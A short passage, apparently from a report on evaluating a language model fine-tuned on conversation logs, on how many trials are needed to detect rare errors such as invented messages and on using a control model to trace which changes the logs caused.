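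Rarer errors take more trials to measure. If the rate of invented messages doubles from 1% to 2%, 2,700 trials on each model would give about 27 errors before and 54 after, a gap of three standard errors. Detecting a rise from 0.01% to 0.02% with the same confidence takes 270,000 trials on each. The turn-taking test will therefore need the most trials, although most of the counting can be automated.

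A third copy of the model, trained for equally long on data without logs, would show whether the logs caused a change or any further training would have. If only turn-taking got worse, the developer should look for truncated replies and invented messages in the logs. If the model played the game badly only when style and tag conflicted, it would make sense to add examples with conflicting cues. If only self-attribution changed, that would suggest the cause was the template or the age of the replies. A wrong name would suggest a problem in the few conversations in which somebody asked for the model's name.
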